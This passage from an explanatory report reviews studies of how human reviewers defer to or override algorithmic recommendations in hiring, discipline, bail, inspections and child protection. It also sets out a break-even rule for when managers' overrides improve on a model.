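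Participants chose candidates for 16 occupations, half well paid, such as construction manager, and half poorly paid, such as housekeeper. For each job they had four minutes to pick three people to interview from five CVs. Four candidates had similar qualifications. Two were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth candidate was clearly unsuitable, so anyone who avoided him had to pick two people from one racial group and one from the other, which revealed a preference.

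Wilson and colleagues simulated the AI recommendations so they could control the bias. Without recommendations, or with balanced ones, participants favoured white candidates about as often as other candidates. When the bias was severe, the AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. For well-paid jobs, participants then favoured the recommended group about 90% of the time, whether the bias was for or against white candidates. For poorly paid jobs, they did so about 85% of the time.

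Moderate bias had a proportionate effect. When the AI favoured white candidates for well-paid jobs in 74% of cases on average, participants favoured them in 75%. The AI influenced even participants who thought its recommendations were poor. When it recommended only non-white candidates for well-paid jobs, these participants were still about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates than without AI.

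The study's design partly excuses the participants. The four suitable candidates were similarly qualified, so the recommendation was often all that distinguished them, and using it to break a tie is not unreasonable. Each participant also saw only one severely biased set of recommendations, and recommending two white candidates for one job is not suspicious in itself. The bias becomes visible only across many decisions, so a reviewer who handles cases one at a time may never see it.

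The experiment therefore shows that reviewers can pass a model's faults on to the people it scores. The simulated AI favored some candidates for reasons unrelated to their ability, so the experiment does not show how an accurate model affects a workforce. The result still matters to a firm with an accurate model, because a human reviewer may offer little protection if the model later becomes faulty.

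In *Fired by an algorithm?*, a smaller experiment on discipline, Bartosiak and Modlinski (2022) gave five cases of misconduct to 76 final-year HR management students. For each case, the students chose one of five responses: no consequence (0), verbal counselling (1), a written warning (2), suspension with an improvement plan (3) or dismissal (4). Of the students, 45 saw a recommendation that supposedly came from an algorithm trained on over 1,000 real cases, and the other 31 saw none. In four of the five cases, the recommendation was harsher than the verdicts of six HR professionals who had assessed the cases beforehand.

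| Case | HR professionals | Algorithm | Students without it (mean) | Students with it (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes late, first time | 0 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| 20 minutes late, second time in three months | 1 | 3 | 0.98 | 1.55 |
| Theft of $150, confirmed | 4 | 4 | 3.29 | 3.90 |
| Discrimination, confirmed | 3 | 4 | 3.02 | 3.74 |
| Sexual harassment, accusation still under investigation | 3 | 4 | 0.33 | 3.03 |

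Students who saw the algorithm's recommendation were harsher in every case. They were also faster, averaging 104 seconds for all five cases compared with 133 seconds for students who didn't see it. The difference in harshness was by far the largest in the harassment case, the only one in which nobody had yet established the facts. Students without the algorithm mostly chose to do nothing while the investigation continued, whereas those with it chose suspension on average. One case cannot establish a pattern, but it would make sense for people to rely most on a recommendation when they have the least other information.

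Harsher decisions were sometimes closer to the professionals' verdicts. The algorithm moved students away from those verdicts in three cases but towards them in the theft and harassment cases. Students who rejected a recommendation had to supply their own verdict, so some may have accepted recommendations because it was easier. The sample was small, and Bartosiak and Modlinski excluded four people who took more than five minutes and might have been the most careful.

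Mistaken advice has similar effects outside HR. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge defendants in criminal cases and found that incorrect support from a supposed AI affected their judgments. They also varied whether the support came before or after the participant's own judgment. An employer could ask a supervisor for her view of an employee's time sheet before showing her the model's flag. The firm would then at least have a record of her independent view.

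None of these experiments used a language model to advise recruiters during their ordinary work. A language model can give written reasons with its score, which might help a recruiter notice a mistake but might also make a bad recommendation more persuasive. Wilson and colleagues review earlier research suggesting that explanations can reduce overreliance, but not consistently.

Research published in 2026 is closer to recruiters' actual work. *Resume-ing Control* (2026) is about how much control recruiters believe they have when using generative AI. The Danish research group NERDS has announced a paper by Kaya and Bogers, *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, on gender bias when recruiters and an algorithm recommend candidates together.

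### Intervening in the wrong cases

Persuading reviewers to defer less would not be enough if they then intervened in the wrong cases. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, ran an online experiment in Switzerland with 292 people, just over half of them students at ETH Zurich. Participants predicted US high school students' percentile ranks in a national maths test, using nine facts about each student. They received a recommendation from either a statistical model or another person. One group had to submit it unchanged, while the other 184 participants could adjust it.

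People who could adjust the recommendations changed 63% of them. This made their final predictions slightly worse, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles compared with 17.4 in the group that couldn't adjust them.

Sele and Chugunova then looked at the least accurate quarter of the recommendations, which were off by at least 26 percentiles. Participants changed 60% of these, compared with 64% of the others. Their changes were also smaller for the least accurate quarter, averaging 9.6 percentiles, compared with 11.3 for the rest. These differences are modest, but useful reviewers would change the worst recommendations much more often and by much more.

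Participants also intervened less on large errors when the recommendation came from another person, so excessive trust in algorithms cannot explain much of this pattern. They were just as likely to change an algorithm's recommendation as a person's, although they changed the algorithm's by a little less. A more likely explanation is that they could not recognise large errors. They saw the same nine facts that the statistical model used, and nobody told them during the experiment how accurate their predictions had been. The model makes large errors on students who are much better or worse at maths than others with the same profile, and participants could not identify those students from the profile.

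Participants also had no special expertise in predicting test results. An experienced teacher might have done better, but only if the profile contained signs of an error that the statistical model had missed. Similarly, a supervisor who sees only the time records that the HR model used can catch its errors only if those records contain signs that the model missed, however carefully she reads them.

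## What happened when managers overruled a useful hiring test

Managers who interview applicants learn things about them that no model has. A single firm can hardly tell whether its managers use this information well, because it never finds out how rejected applicants would have done. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied this problem using personnel records from 15 firms that had introduced a job test supplied by the same company.

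The paper's estimates vary by version. Early coverage, such as ERE's *Tests Are Better at Hiring Than You*, reported that testing lengthened job tenure by 15%, but later drafts give a larger figure. The numbers below come from the September 2017 revision of the working paper, before the journal article, *Discretion in Hiring* (2018).

### Green, yellow and red

The firms were hiring for low-skilled service work. Hoffman and colleagues could not disclose the exact job but compared it to data entry, grading standardised tests or working in a call centre. Among workers who had left, the median stay was 99 days, and the firms had paid for training during the first several weeks. The firms therefore wanted to improve tenure more than any other outcome, and the test's maker advertised it as a way to reduce turnover.

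Applicants spent 30 to 60 minutes on an online questionnaire about their technical skills, personality, reasoning and likely behaviour in situations that arise at work. An algorithm compared their answers with those of earlier workers whose performance was known, and rated about 48% of applicants green (high potential), 32% yellow (moderate) and 20% red (low). The firms encouraged their HR managers to consider the colour but let them choose a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one, although some firms had policies against hiring low scorers.

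After testing began, 445 managers made about 91,000 hires from about 400,000 applicants. In the average group of applicants, they hired 23% of green applicants, 18% of yellows and 8% of reds.

The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare workers hired at the same location before and after testing began. They adjusted for the date of hiring, changes at each firm, local unemployment and each location's existing trend. Testing raised tenure by 0.23 log points (standard error 0.06), or just over 25%, and raised the share of hires who stayed a year by 7.5 percentage points. Managers could still overrule the test, so these results measure the benefit of having its advice, not the effect of hiring strictly by its colour ratings.

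### Why good and bad managers can look alike

Hoffman and colleagues call it an exception when a manager hires a yellow applicant and leaves a green one without a job. The manager may have noticed something the questionnaire missed, or she may like the applicant for reasons unrelated to the work. The researchers use a model of the manager's choice to work out which explanation fits.

Let *a* be the applicant's value to the firm. Let *b* be anything else that attracts the manager, such as a shared hobby or a confident manner that she wrongly takes for ability. She prefers applicants with a high value of

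(1 − *k*)*a* + *kb*,

where *k* is the weight on *b*. A manager with *k* = 0 wants what the firm wants and makes no systematic mistakes, while one with *k* = 1 ignores the applicant's value to the firm altogether. She sees *b* directly but has to estimate *a* from the colour and from her own impression in the interview, which may be more or less reliable.

The theory uses only two colours. On average, a green applicant is worth μ<sub>G</sub> to the firm and a yellow one μ<sub>Y</sub>, which is less. Let σ² be the variance that her private information adds to her estimates of applicants of the same colour, and σ<sub>b</sub>² the variance of *b*. An uninformative interview leaves σ² at zero, because she then rates all greens alike and all yellows alike. The average green's lead over the average yellow, in standard deviations of the manager's own ratings, is

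(μ<sub>G</sub> − μ<sub>Y</sub>) / √(σ² + (*k*/(1 − *k*))²σ<sub>b</sub>²).

The manager hires more yellows when this lead is smaller. Better information raises σ², since a manager who learns a lot from interviews will find some yellows who are better than most greens. More bias raises *k*/(1 − *k*), which gives *b* more weight relative to the colour. Both changes increase the denominator, which shrinks the lead and produces more exceptions, so a firm cannot tell a perceptive manager from a biased one by counting exceptions.

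It can learn more from how the hires turn out. Suppose half the applicants are green and the manager hires a fifth of all applicants. The average yellow applicant is worth 0 and the average green applicant is worth 1. In the table, σ² is 1 for an informed manager and 0 for an uninformed one. A biased manager has *k* = 0.5 and σ<sub>b</sub>² = 1.

| Manager | Yellow share of hires | Average value of hires |
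|---|---|---|
| Picks greens at random | 0% | 1.00 |
| Informed and unbiased | 18% | 2.07 |
| Uninformed and biased | 18% | 0.82 |
| Informed and biased | 26% | 1.67 |

The informed, unbiased manager and the uninformed, biased one hire the same share of yellows, but the first doubles the value of the firm's hires and the second reduces it. If no manager were biased, those who made more exceptions would be better informed, and their hires would be better. So if managers who make more exceptions have worse hires, some of those exceptions must result from bias or error.

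This reasoning can reveal bias, but it does not show that the firm should take the decision away from its managers. The informed but biased manager makes more exceptions than her unbiased colleague and gets worse hires, which is the pattern that indicates bias, though she still does far better than someone who simply follows the test's colour ratings.

### Measuring exceptions

To compare real managers, Hoffman and colleagues needed a measure that did not depend on luck with applicants. A manager with two greens for ten jobs has to hire some yellows or reds. They grouped together everyone a manager was considering at one location in one month, including people who had applied in the previous four months and whom nobody had yet hired. Each yellow hire counts as one exception for every green left unhired. Each red hire counts as one for every green or yellow left unhired. The exception rate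 is

(yellows hired × greens not hired + reds hired × greens and yellows not hired) / maximum possible,

where the maximum is what the manager would reach by hiring all the reds first, then the yellows, until she had filled the jobs.

Suppose five greens, three yellows and two reds apply for three jobs, and the manager hires two greens and a yellow. She has made 3 exceptions, because she hired the yellow over the three remaining greens. She would have made the most exceptions by hiring both reds and one yellow. Each red would have passed over five greens and two yellows, and the yellow would have passed over five greens, for a total of 19. Her exception rate is the 3 exceptions she made divided by that maximum of 19, or 16%. If she had hired a red instead of the yellow, she would have passed over three greens and three yellows, and her rate would have been 6/19, or 32%.

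The average exception rate in the study was 22%. The rate measures how far a manager moved from the test's ranking towards its exact reverse, so it is not the percentage of recommendations that managers overruled. In the example, one hire in three goes against the test, yet the rate is 16%. Most managers paid some attention to the colours, since 86% of hires came from groups in which managers made fewer exceptions than random hiring would have produced. But exception rates varied widely between managers, with a standard deviation of about ten percentage points, and the main result depends on this variation.

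### More exceptions, shorter stays

In section V of their paper, Hoffman and colleagues compare managers at the same location who were choosing from similar groups of applicants. An exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with job tenure among hires that was 0.056 log points shorter (standard error 0.028), or a little over 5%. For someone who would otherwise have stayed 99 days, that is about five days. The effect is modest and only just significant at the 5% level. With fewer adjustments, it is slightly larger, at 0.068 log points.

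Comparing locations gives a bigger difference. At a location with an average exception rate, testing raised tenure by 0.23 log points, and each standard deviation increase in the exception rate reduced that gain by 0.14 (standard error 0.06). Testing would therefore have lengthened tenure by about 10% where the exception rate was one standard deviation above average, and by about 46% where it was one standard deviation below. Attributing the whole difference to overrides would be misleading, because locations differ from one another in more ways than colleagues in the same office do.

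Workers rated red seem to account for much of the damage. Greens hired by managers who made many exceptions stayed about as long as other greens, and the same was true of yellows, but reds hired by those managers left sooner than other reds.

In a press report, *Who's better at making hiring decisions, job tests or managers* (2015), Hoffman suggested that people usually overestimate what they can learn about an applicant. The data cannot separate this mistake from favouritism, because the model includes both in *b*.

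The researchers also can't rule out that recruiters overrode the test to meet hiring deadlines. A manager at the test company told them that recruiters always had targets for filling jobs, such as 20 new hires by 1 March, and often, but not always, had targets for how long people stayed. A recruiter who hires a red applicant to meet a deadline is doing what her employer rewards, but the model would still classify her as biased. In that case, the firm could improve its hires by changing her targets, without limiting her authority to override the test.

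### Could the managers have been right?

The records show whom the firms hired but not whom they made offers to. If a green applicant turns the job down and the manager then hires a yellow, the data show an exception even though the manager followed the test. Greens may also have found other work during the four months in which the study still counted them as available. Averaging over each manager's groups of applicants, typically 18, should even out some of these false exceptions. Hoffman and colleagues repeated the analysis using only groups with at least as many greens as jobs, which covered 84% of hires. The link between exceptions and shorter tenure became stronger, at 0.11 log points for each standard deviation.

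This makes refusals unlikely to explain the whole result, but they could still explain part of it. A recruiter who is slow to return calls might lose her best green applicants to other employers and hire people who are less keen to stay. She would appear to overrule the test too often when her actual fault is slowness, and comparing her with colleagues at the same location would not correct the mistake.

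Another difficulty is that managers weren't randomly assigned how often to depart from the test. They chose, and some may have overruled it more because their green applicants happened to be weak that month. Hoffman and colleagues adjusted for the size and colours of each group. They also looked for green applicants whom a manager passed over one month but who started work in a later one, and compared them with the people she had chosen ahead of them. If her exceptions reflected good information, the people she chose first should have stayed longer.

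Applicants the test rated green who were passed over and hired later stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed about 12% longer than the reds hired ahead of them. Passed-over greens stayed only about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could easily be chance. Greens who started some months after applying stayed about as long as those who started at once, so late starters were not simply better workers who had been busy elsewhere.

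This is the most persuasive evidence in the paper because it concerns individual choices and not just a manager's habits. It also narrows the conclusion, since choosing a red applicant over a better-rated one was usually a mistake, but choosing a yellow over a green may have done the firm little or no harm. The comparison leaves out greens the firm never hired, though, and they may have been worse than those it hired later.

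Tenure is also only part of what makes a good worker. A manager might knowingly hire someone who will work fast but leave early. Six of the firms recorded output per hour for about 62,000 workers, a quarter of all hires. Workers hired by managers with an exception rate one standard deviation higher produced 0.11 fewer units an hour, against an average of 8.4. The difference is not statistically significant, but the estimate is precise enough to rule out a gain larger than 1.7% of a standard deviation in output, so the managers were evidently not trading tenure for speed.

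The test's colour ratings did not predict how fast people worked. Workers rated green averaged 8.4 units an hour, those rated yellow 8.3 and those rated red 9.2, but the red group's advantage disappeared when the researchers compared workers within the same firm. The test was useful for the outcome its maker stressed, but a manager who cared mostly about output had little reason to follow it.

The paper's conclusion became more careful between versions. ERE quotes the early version as saying that managers exercise discretion "because they are biased or have poor judgement". The 2017 abstract says they "often" overrule the test for such reasons, and "not only because they have superior private information". The National Bureau of Economic Research's digest of the early version, *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring* (2016), goes further, saying that relying on test scores identifies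 long-staying workers better than allowing discretion does. The study has no direct evidence for this, because its firms did not require managers to hire strictly by the test. It gives more support for limiting the managers who make the most exceptions, perhaps with a cap, than for removing everyone's authority to override.

The managers in the study also had unusually few ways to become good at overriding the test. They were recruiters who generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn which of their hunches had been wrong. The people they hired did repetitive work alone, so an interview could reveal less than it would for a job that depends on teamwork or judgement. Hoffman and colleagues therefore warn against applying the result to more skilled jobs.

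### Recruiters and an AI judge the same interviews

*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment, led from Monash University in Australia, that tests the role of private information more directly and in more skilled work. The researchers advertised real jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States and collected 1,019 recorded interviews, in which applicants answered set questions with no interviewer present. A widely used commercial AI tool and at least one of four professional recruiters scored every interview on the same criteria. The AI had only a transcript, while the recruiters could hear the applicants and often see them.

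About a year later, Avery and colleagues found roughly 80% of the applicants on LinkedIn. Applicants with an AI score one standard deviation higher were 7.2 percentage points more likely to have found a new job or role, compared with 3.9 points for the same difference in recruiters' scores. When the researchers analyzed both scores together, the AI's figure barely changed, at 6.8 points, while the recruiters' fell to 0.9 and was indistinguishable from zero. What recruiters learned from applicants' voices and faces seems to have added very little to what the AI learned from their words.

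The evidence is weaker than this contrast suggests. For finding a new job, the gap between the two scores is significant only at the 10% level. The gap is clearer for the seniority of the applicant's latest job, but Avery and colleagues had not preregistered that outcome. The AI's score on its own explained only 2% of the variation in who found a new job, so neither score could predict much about an individual.

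The evidence may also be circular. Most of the largest US companies use the same tool, so some high-scoring applicants may have found work because another employer used it to score them. Getting a job elsewhere is also at best indirect evidence of how well someone would have done in the job they applied for.

Mistaken confidence might come from first impressions. The recruiters' score for an applicant's first answer had a correlation above 0.80 with their score for each later answer, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for the AI. They appear to have formed an impression in the first two minutes and kept it. In Hoffman and colleagues' model, such an impression would be part of *b* to the extent that it is unrelated to ability.

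But the recruiters never saw the AI's scores, so they had nothing to overrule. If they had seen the scores, they might have deferred to the AI on most applicants and disagreed only where they had noticed something important. An experiment in which people and an AI judge separately cannot show how good those disagreements would have been.

### Recruiters choose after an AI interview

*Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) studied a hiring process in which an AI screens applicants before recruiters choose among them. The study randomly divided about 37,000 applicants for a junior software job between two routes. On the conventional route, recruiters chose finalists using applications and an automated résumé score. On the other, an AI interviewed applicants for up to 45 minutes, and recruiters chose finalists from those who passed, using the AI's report, the video and the transcript.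 Thirty-five people from each route had a final interview with someone who did not know which route they had taken.

Nineteen finalists from the AI route passed (54%), compared with 12 from the conventional route (34%). The difference of 20 percentage points has a standard error of 12, so chance could plausibly explain it. Adjusting for the finalists' characteristics raises the difference to 26 points, which is significant at the 5% level. The trial did not follow anyone's performance at work. Two of the four researchers are affiliated with micro1, the company that sells the AI interviewer and advertised the job.

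Applicants also had to do much more in the AI route. Only about a quarter of those invited completed the interview, and people with more experience were somewhat more likely to drop out. Aka and colleagues estimate that applicants spent about 45 hours for each hour the process saved a recruiter. In the Monash experiment, 40% of applicants completed a recorded interview, while 85% of those who had no interview confirmed that they were still interested. An AI assessment can therefore change who gets hired before a manager receives any recommendation.

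Recruiters made the selection on both routes, so the trial cannot show whether the AI would have done better without them. One comparison suggests that they helped. Five months later, 23% of the 286 people who passed the AI interview had found a new job elsewhere, compared with more than a third of the 35 whom recruiters picked from that group. On the conventional route, the figure was about 18% for both the recruiters' picks and all the applicants with the top résumé score. Recruiters may have chosen better when they could watch an interview than when they had only a résumé and a score, but with 35 people in each group, a few job offers would erase the difference.

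## When a manager's override improves on the model

A recruiter who watches an interview may notice something that a résumé score leaves out, but she will sometimes be wrong when she disagrees with the score. Her overrides improve on the model only if she is right often enough in those cases, and how often is enough depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### The break-even rule

When a supervisor overturns a flag for falsified time records, she either saves an honest employee from dismissal or keeps a falsifier in post. Let *w* be the cost of a wrongful dismissal and *m* the cost of a missed falsifier, in any unit that lets the firm compare them. If a share *q* of the flags she overturns were wrong, her average override saves *qw* and costs (1 − *q*)*m*. Overriding therefore pays when

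*q* > *m* / (*w* + *m*).

If wrongly dismissing an employee is as bad as clearing one who cheated, a manager's overrides improve on the model only if more than half of the flags she overturns were wrong. If a wrongful dismissal is four times as bad, more than a fifth is enough. By the same rule, a manager who thinks a wrongful dismissal is four times as bad should clear an employee if she sees more than a 20% chance that the flag is wrong, even if she still thinks he probably cheated.

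In the time-record example, the model flags 90 falsifiers and 95 honest employees, and misses 10 falsifiers. Suppose well-informed managers overturn 80% of the wrong flags and 10% of the right ones, while uninformed managers overturn 40% of all flags at random. The table compares the results for both groups of managers with policies without overrides, including the higher cut-off that caught 60 falsifiers and flagged 19 honest employees.

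| | Wrongful dismissals | Rightful dismissals | Missed falsifiers | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow every flag | 95 | 90 | 10 | 105 |
| Informed managers | 19 | 81 | 19 | 38 |
| Guessing managers | 57 | 54 | 46 | 103 |
| Higher cut-off, no overrides | 19 | 60 | 40 | 59 |
| Dismiss nobody | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The informed managers overturn 76 wrong flags and 9 right ones, so *q* is 89%. Their overrides do more good than harm unless a missed falsifier is more than eight times as bad as a wrongful dismissal.

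The managers who guess overturn 38 wrong flags and 36 right ones, so their *q* is 51%. That is just enough to pass the test if the two mistakes are equally bad. They pass because 51% of all flags are wrong, so anyone who clears flagged employees at random will be right about that often. To find out whether its managers can tell wrong flags from right ones, the firm should also compare *q* with the share of all flags that are wrong.

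A firm that only wants fewer dismissals can raise the cut-off instead of having managers guess. The higher cut-off leads to 19 wrongful dismissals, the same number as with informed managers, but it misses 40 falsifiers, while the managers miss 19. The 21 extra falsifiers the managers catch are a fair measure of what their knowledge adds.

Even when overrides improve on the model, the remaining dismissals may not be justified. By the same reasoning, a dismissal is worthwhile only if the chance that the employee is guilty exceeds *w*/(*w* + *m*). Of the 100 people whom the informed managers leave on the list, 81 are falsifiers, so dismissing all 100 is worthwhile only if a wrongful dismissal is less than about 4.3 times as bad as a missed falsifier. Someone who thinks it is ten times as bad should prefer to dismiss nobody on this evidence, even after the managers' overrides.

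As the model improves, managers also have to get better at telling wrong flags from right ones if their overrides are to reduce total errors. Suppose the firm improves its model until it wrongly flags only 10 honest employees while still catching 90 falsifiers. If managers again overturn 80% of wrong flags and 10% of right ones, they clear 8 honest employees and 9 falsifiers, and total errors rise from 20 to 21. The managers are as perceptive as before, but there are far fewer wrong flags to overturn. Their overrides would still be useful if dismissing an honest employee were clearly worse than missing a falsifier.

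### Overrides that made decisions worse

Firms rarely know *q*, because they seldom learn the truth about everyone they dismiss. Researchers who study bail decisions have the same problem. When a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody finds out whether he would have skipped court or committed a crime if released.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) avoided this problem in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. They studied 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large city on the US East Coast, where an algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. The judges could override it for any reason, and they overrode 12% of its release recommendations and 54% of its detention recommendations.

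A judge may override the algorithm only because she wants to release more people, even if she agrees with it about who is most dangerous. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 80% with the lowest scores. This is the same idea as comparing the informed managers with a higher cut-off.

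The estimate was possible because the court's rota assigned judges to cases roughly at random, so the judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, so the misconduct rate among the people they released was close to the rate for all defendants below that score, including those whom stricter judges detained. The researchers extrapolated the pattern across judges to a judge who would release everybody.

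On average, misconduct under the judges was 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. The standard error on that estimate is about six points, so the share who beat the algorithm could be close to zero or as high as a fifth. About 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, although that figure is imprecise (standard error 14 points).

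To find what distinguished the better judges, Angelova and colleagues split the 62 into a stronger and a weaker group. The stronger group included everyone with more than about a 10% estimated chance of doing at least as well as the algorithm, so it is a broader category than the judges who actually beat it. The two groups overrode the algorithm equally often and for similar-looking defendants, and they had similar experience and politics. Judges with a career in law enforcement were less likely to be in the stronger group, and no other background characteristic predicted a judge's group.

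The difference seems to lie in how the judges used facts that the algorithm lacked. The researchers modeled each group's usual decisions from the facts that both the judges and the algorithm had. The stronger judges made better decisions than their group's model and the weaker judges made worse ones, so whatever else the judges considered helped the stronger group and misled the weaker one.

Weaker judges were less likely to release defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact was a strong predictor of risk. After they handled a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. Stronger judges did not react this way. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the stronger ones put more weight on mental health,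 drug use and ability to pay, and less on race.

The judges had private information, but most could not tell which of it mattered. They also had little chance to gather more. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant no questions.

Restaurant inspectors had more freedom to use what they knew, but that did not clearly help. *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2023) evaluated a pilot in a US city whose inspectors could not visit every restaurant on time. An earlier draft with the same title, by Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, describes how the pilot worked. Each inspector listed the restaurants he intended to visit. The city mixed these with the top choices of two algorithms, one of which just averaged past violations, and asked inspectors to work down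 the combined list. It told them that the additions came from data but not that an algorithm had chosen them.

Restaurants that only the inspectors had chosen averaged 6.8 violation points. Those the algorithms chose scored about five points more, equivalent to one extra serious violation, such as insufficient refrigeration. Yet inspectors visited 58% of the restaurants that only they had ranked highly, compared with 27% and 29% of those that only one of the algorithms had ranked highly.

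The inspectors may have had good reasons, since they also have to consider travel and overdue visits. But the draft finds that one of the algorithm's choices was often closer than the restaurant the inspector visited next. The restaurants inspectors picked were slightly more overdue, though not significantly so in statistical terms, and had no more serious violations. The published version is slightly more favorable to the inspectors, finding that they partly considered other aims but did not substantially improve on them overall.

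Nobody knows what the inspectors would have found in the restaurants they skipped. If those restaurants were unusually clean, the inspectors missed fewer violations than the averages suggest. Glaeser and colleagues checked whether inspectors had mainly picked the restaurants the algorithms ranked highest, which would have exaggerated the algorithms' advantage, and found no sign that they had.

### Overrides that seem to have helped

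The most encouraging evidence comes from child protection. *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial, with a sample of 4,681, in a US county where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random set of families, the teams could look up a score from 1 to 20 estimating how likely a child was to enter foster care within two years. The workers didn't have to consult the score and could investigate whomever they chose, but they looked at it in at least 73% of decisions.

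Children had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries when the score was available for their family, although the teams did not investigate more families overall. The teams investigated more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those in better health, and they did not do this simply by investigating more of the children with high scores.

This shows that workers with the score did better than workers without it, but it doesn't directly show that they did better than the score alone. Legal and practical obstacles ruled out a group in which the algorithm decided, so Grimon and Mills estimated the results of score-only decisions and of a rule requiring an investigation above a certain score. They conclude that workers with the score probably did better than either. That conclusion is less secure than the finding on injuries because it relies on estimated outcomes that nobody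 observed.

The workers plausibly had an advantage because they knew the caller's new allegation, while the algorithm used only past welfare records. Notes from the team's discussions suggest that the score led workers to consider how a family's circumstances had changed. They may also have been judging whether an investigation would help, which is a more useful question than how high the risk is. A child can be at high risk and gain little from another investigation, so a team that passes over a high score may still agree with the prediction.

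College advisers also used information that an algorithm lacked. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) analysed an advising programme at Georgia State University that combined an algorithmic early warning system with regular meetings. In a randomised trial with 1,037 students, the programme had raised grades after four years and the graduation rate by 7% after six. For 5,269 meetings, five advisers recorded what they did, such as sending a student to an instructor or correcting a schedule.

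Schechtman and colleagues compared students who looked alike on the facts an algorithm could have used. Among these students, five kinds of adviser action were still related to how the students later did, and these made up about two-thirds of all the actions advisers took. The advisers may have been responding to something else about the students. Their notes mention money troubles, career plans and personal circumstances, which fits this explanation.

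Passing the test is necessary for expert judgement but does not prove it. An adviser might notice that a student is struggling and still recommend something useless, and the data would look much the same. The trial tested the whole programme, so it does not show how much of the benefit came from the advisers' discretion. Georgia State was the only one of the 11 institutions in the wider trial with significant gains.

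### What carries over to HR

Bail judges have one legal aim, to release most defendants while keeping misconduct low, and courts record whether they achieve it. A manager deciding on a promotion may reasonably care about performance, teamwork and who else is likely to leave. If she overrides the model, she may be mistaken about performance or may be pursuing one of the other aims. A dismissal for falsified records is more like a bail decision, because the employee either falsified the records or did not.

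A supervisor who has worked with someone for three years has far more private information than a judge with a report, so she might do much better than the judges did. But she also has friends and rivals on her team, and her budget may improve if someone leaves. In the hiring-test study, managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, which is a reason to think HR has the same problem as the judges.

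The consequences of mistakes also differ. When a child protection team acts on a misleading score, an investigator visits a family unnecessarily, which may be frightening but is easier to put right than a lost job. An adviser's mistake might waste a student's afternoon. These studies are therefore better evidence about decisions to look more closely at someone than about decisions to dismiss them.

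Finally, the judges in the bail study decided an average of about 610 cases each. Few managers see that many flags for misconduct in a career. It seems reasonable to borrow these studies' findings about when overrides help, but not the 90% figure.

### What a competent override requires

The break-even calculation implies that a supervisor needs private information to improve on the model. If she has only the time records, and the model already uses them well, her *q* will stay near 51% however hard she tries. Even a crude model may be hard to beat on the facts it has. The bail algorithm was a deliberately simple points system, yet the stronger judges did no better than it at using the facts that both had.

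The information must also be relevant, and a manager can learn what is relevant only if she finds out how her past overrides turned out. Dismissals make this difficult, because a later audit may expose a falsifier she cleared, but when she confirms a wrong flag, the honest employee leaves and she may never hear that she was wrong. A manager who learns only about the falsifiers she cleared will probably become harsher, whether or not she should. Angelova and colleagues suggest giving judges regular feedback on released defendants who went on to commit misconduct, but they did not test this. A firm would need to check a random sample of both overturned and confirmed flags, ideally before anyone loses a job.

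Overrides achieve less when managers lack the time to examine every file. If the informed managers in the example could examine only 60 of the 185 files, they would clear about 25 honest employees instead of 76.

A well-informed manager can still do harm if her aims do not match the purpose of the decision. She may know that her best salesman falsified his records and clear him because she needs his sales. More time and better information would only make her better at protecting him. Aims can also be a reason to value human judgement, as with the social workers who may have considered whether an investigation would help. The firm has to settle whether the manager's extra aim belongs in the decision before it can count her override as a mistake.

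### Ways to grant discretion

A firm that can't be sure its managers meet these conditions might limit how often they may disagree with the model. Alex Frankel's *Selecting Applicants* (2021) analyzes such limits in theory, for a firm whose hiring managers have useful information but are also biased. Under some conditions, the best contract lets a manager hire any group of applicants whose average test score is high enough. If the required average is 70, she can hire someone who scored 50 if she also hires someone who scored 90. Each exception restricts whom else she can hire, which discourages her from making one for a weak reason.

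This is theory, and the hiring-test study supports it only indirectly, since none of its firms tried such a contract. A cap also suits hiring much better than dismissals, because a low-scoring applicant has no particular claim to the job, while all 95 honest employees have a claim to keep theirs. A tight cap, like an adherence target, would make managers dismiss people they knew to be innocent.

*Budgeting Discretion*, by Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), models a caseworker who has a fixed number of overrides to use over a longer series of cases. Her best policy is to use an override only when the gain is at least as large as the expected value of saving it for later.

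Suppose a supervisor has two cases left to decide but only one override, and an override in each case is equally likely to gain 0, 2 or 10. Saving the override for the second case has an expected gain of 4, so she should use it on the first case if the gain there is 10 but not if it is 2. If a gain of 2 means sparing an employee an unjustified warning, he gets the warning because the next case might be worse. With more overrides, she could spare him. The theory also implies that she should be more willing to save an override if rare cases bring very large gains.

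Pokharel and colleagues compare the theory with records from homelessness services in St. Louis. Caseworkers overrode the usual assignment in favour of a type of housing more often when places in it had recently opened up. They also made more overrides on Mondays and early in the financial year. The researchers treat these patterns as descriptive because staffing and intake schedules could also produce them. The comparison does not test whether giving people a budget improves decisions. The theory also assumes that the caseworker knows exactly how much each override would gain, so it leaves out the mistakes that worry employers most. Under a budget, an honest employee's job could also depend on how many colleagues the model had flagged before him.

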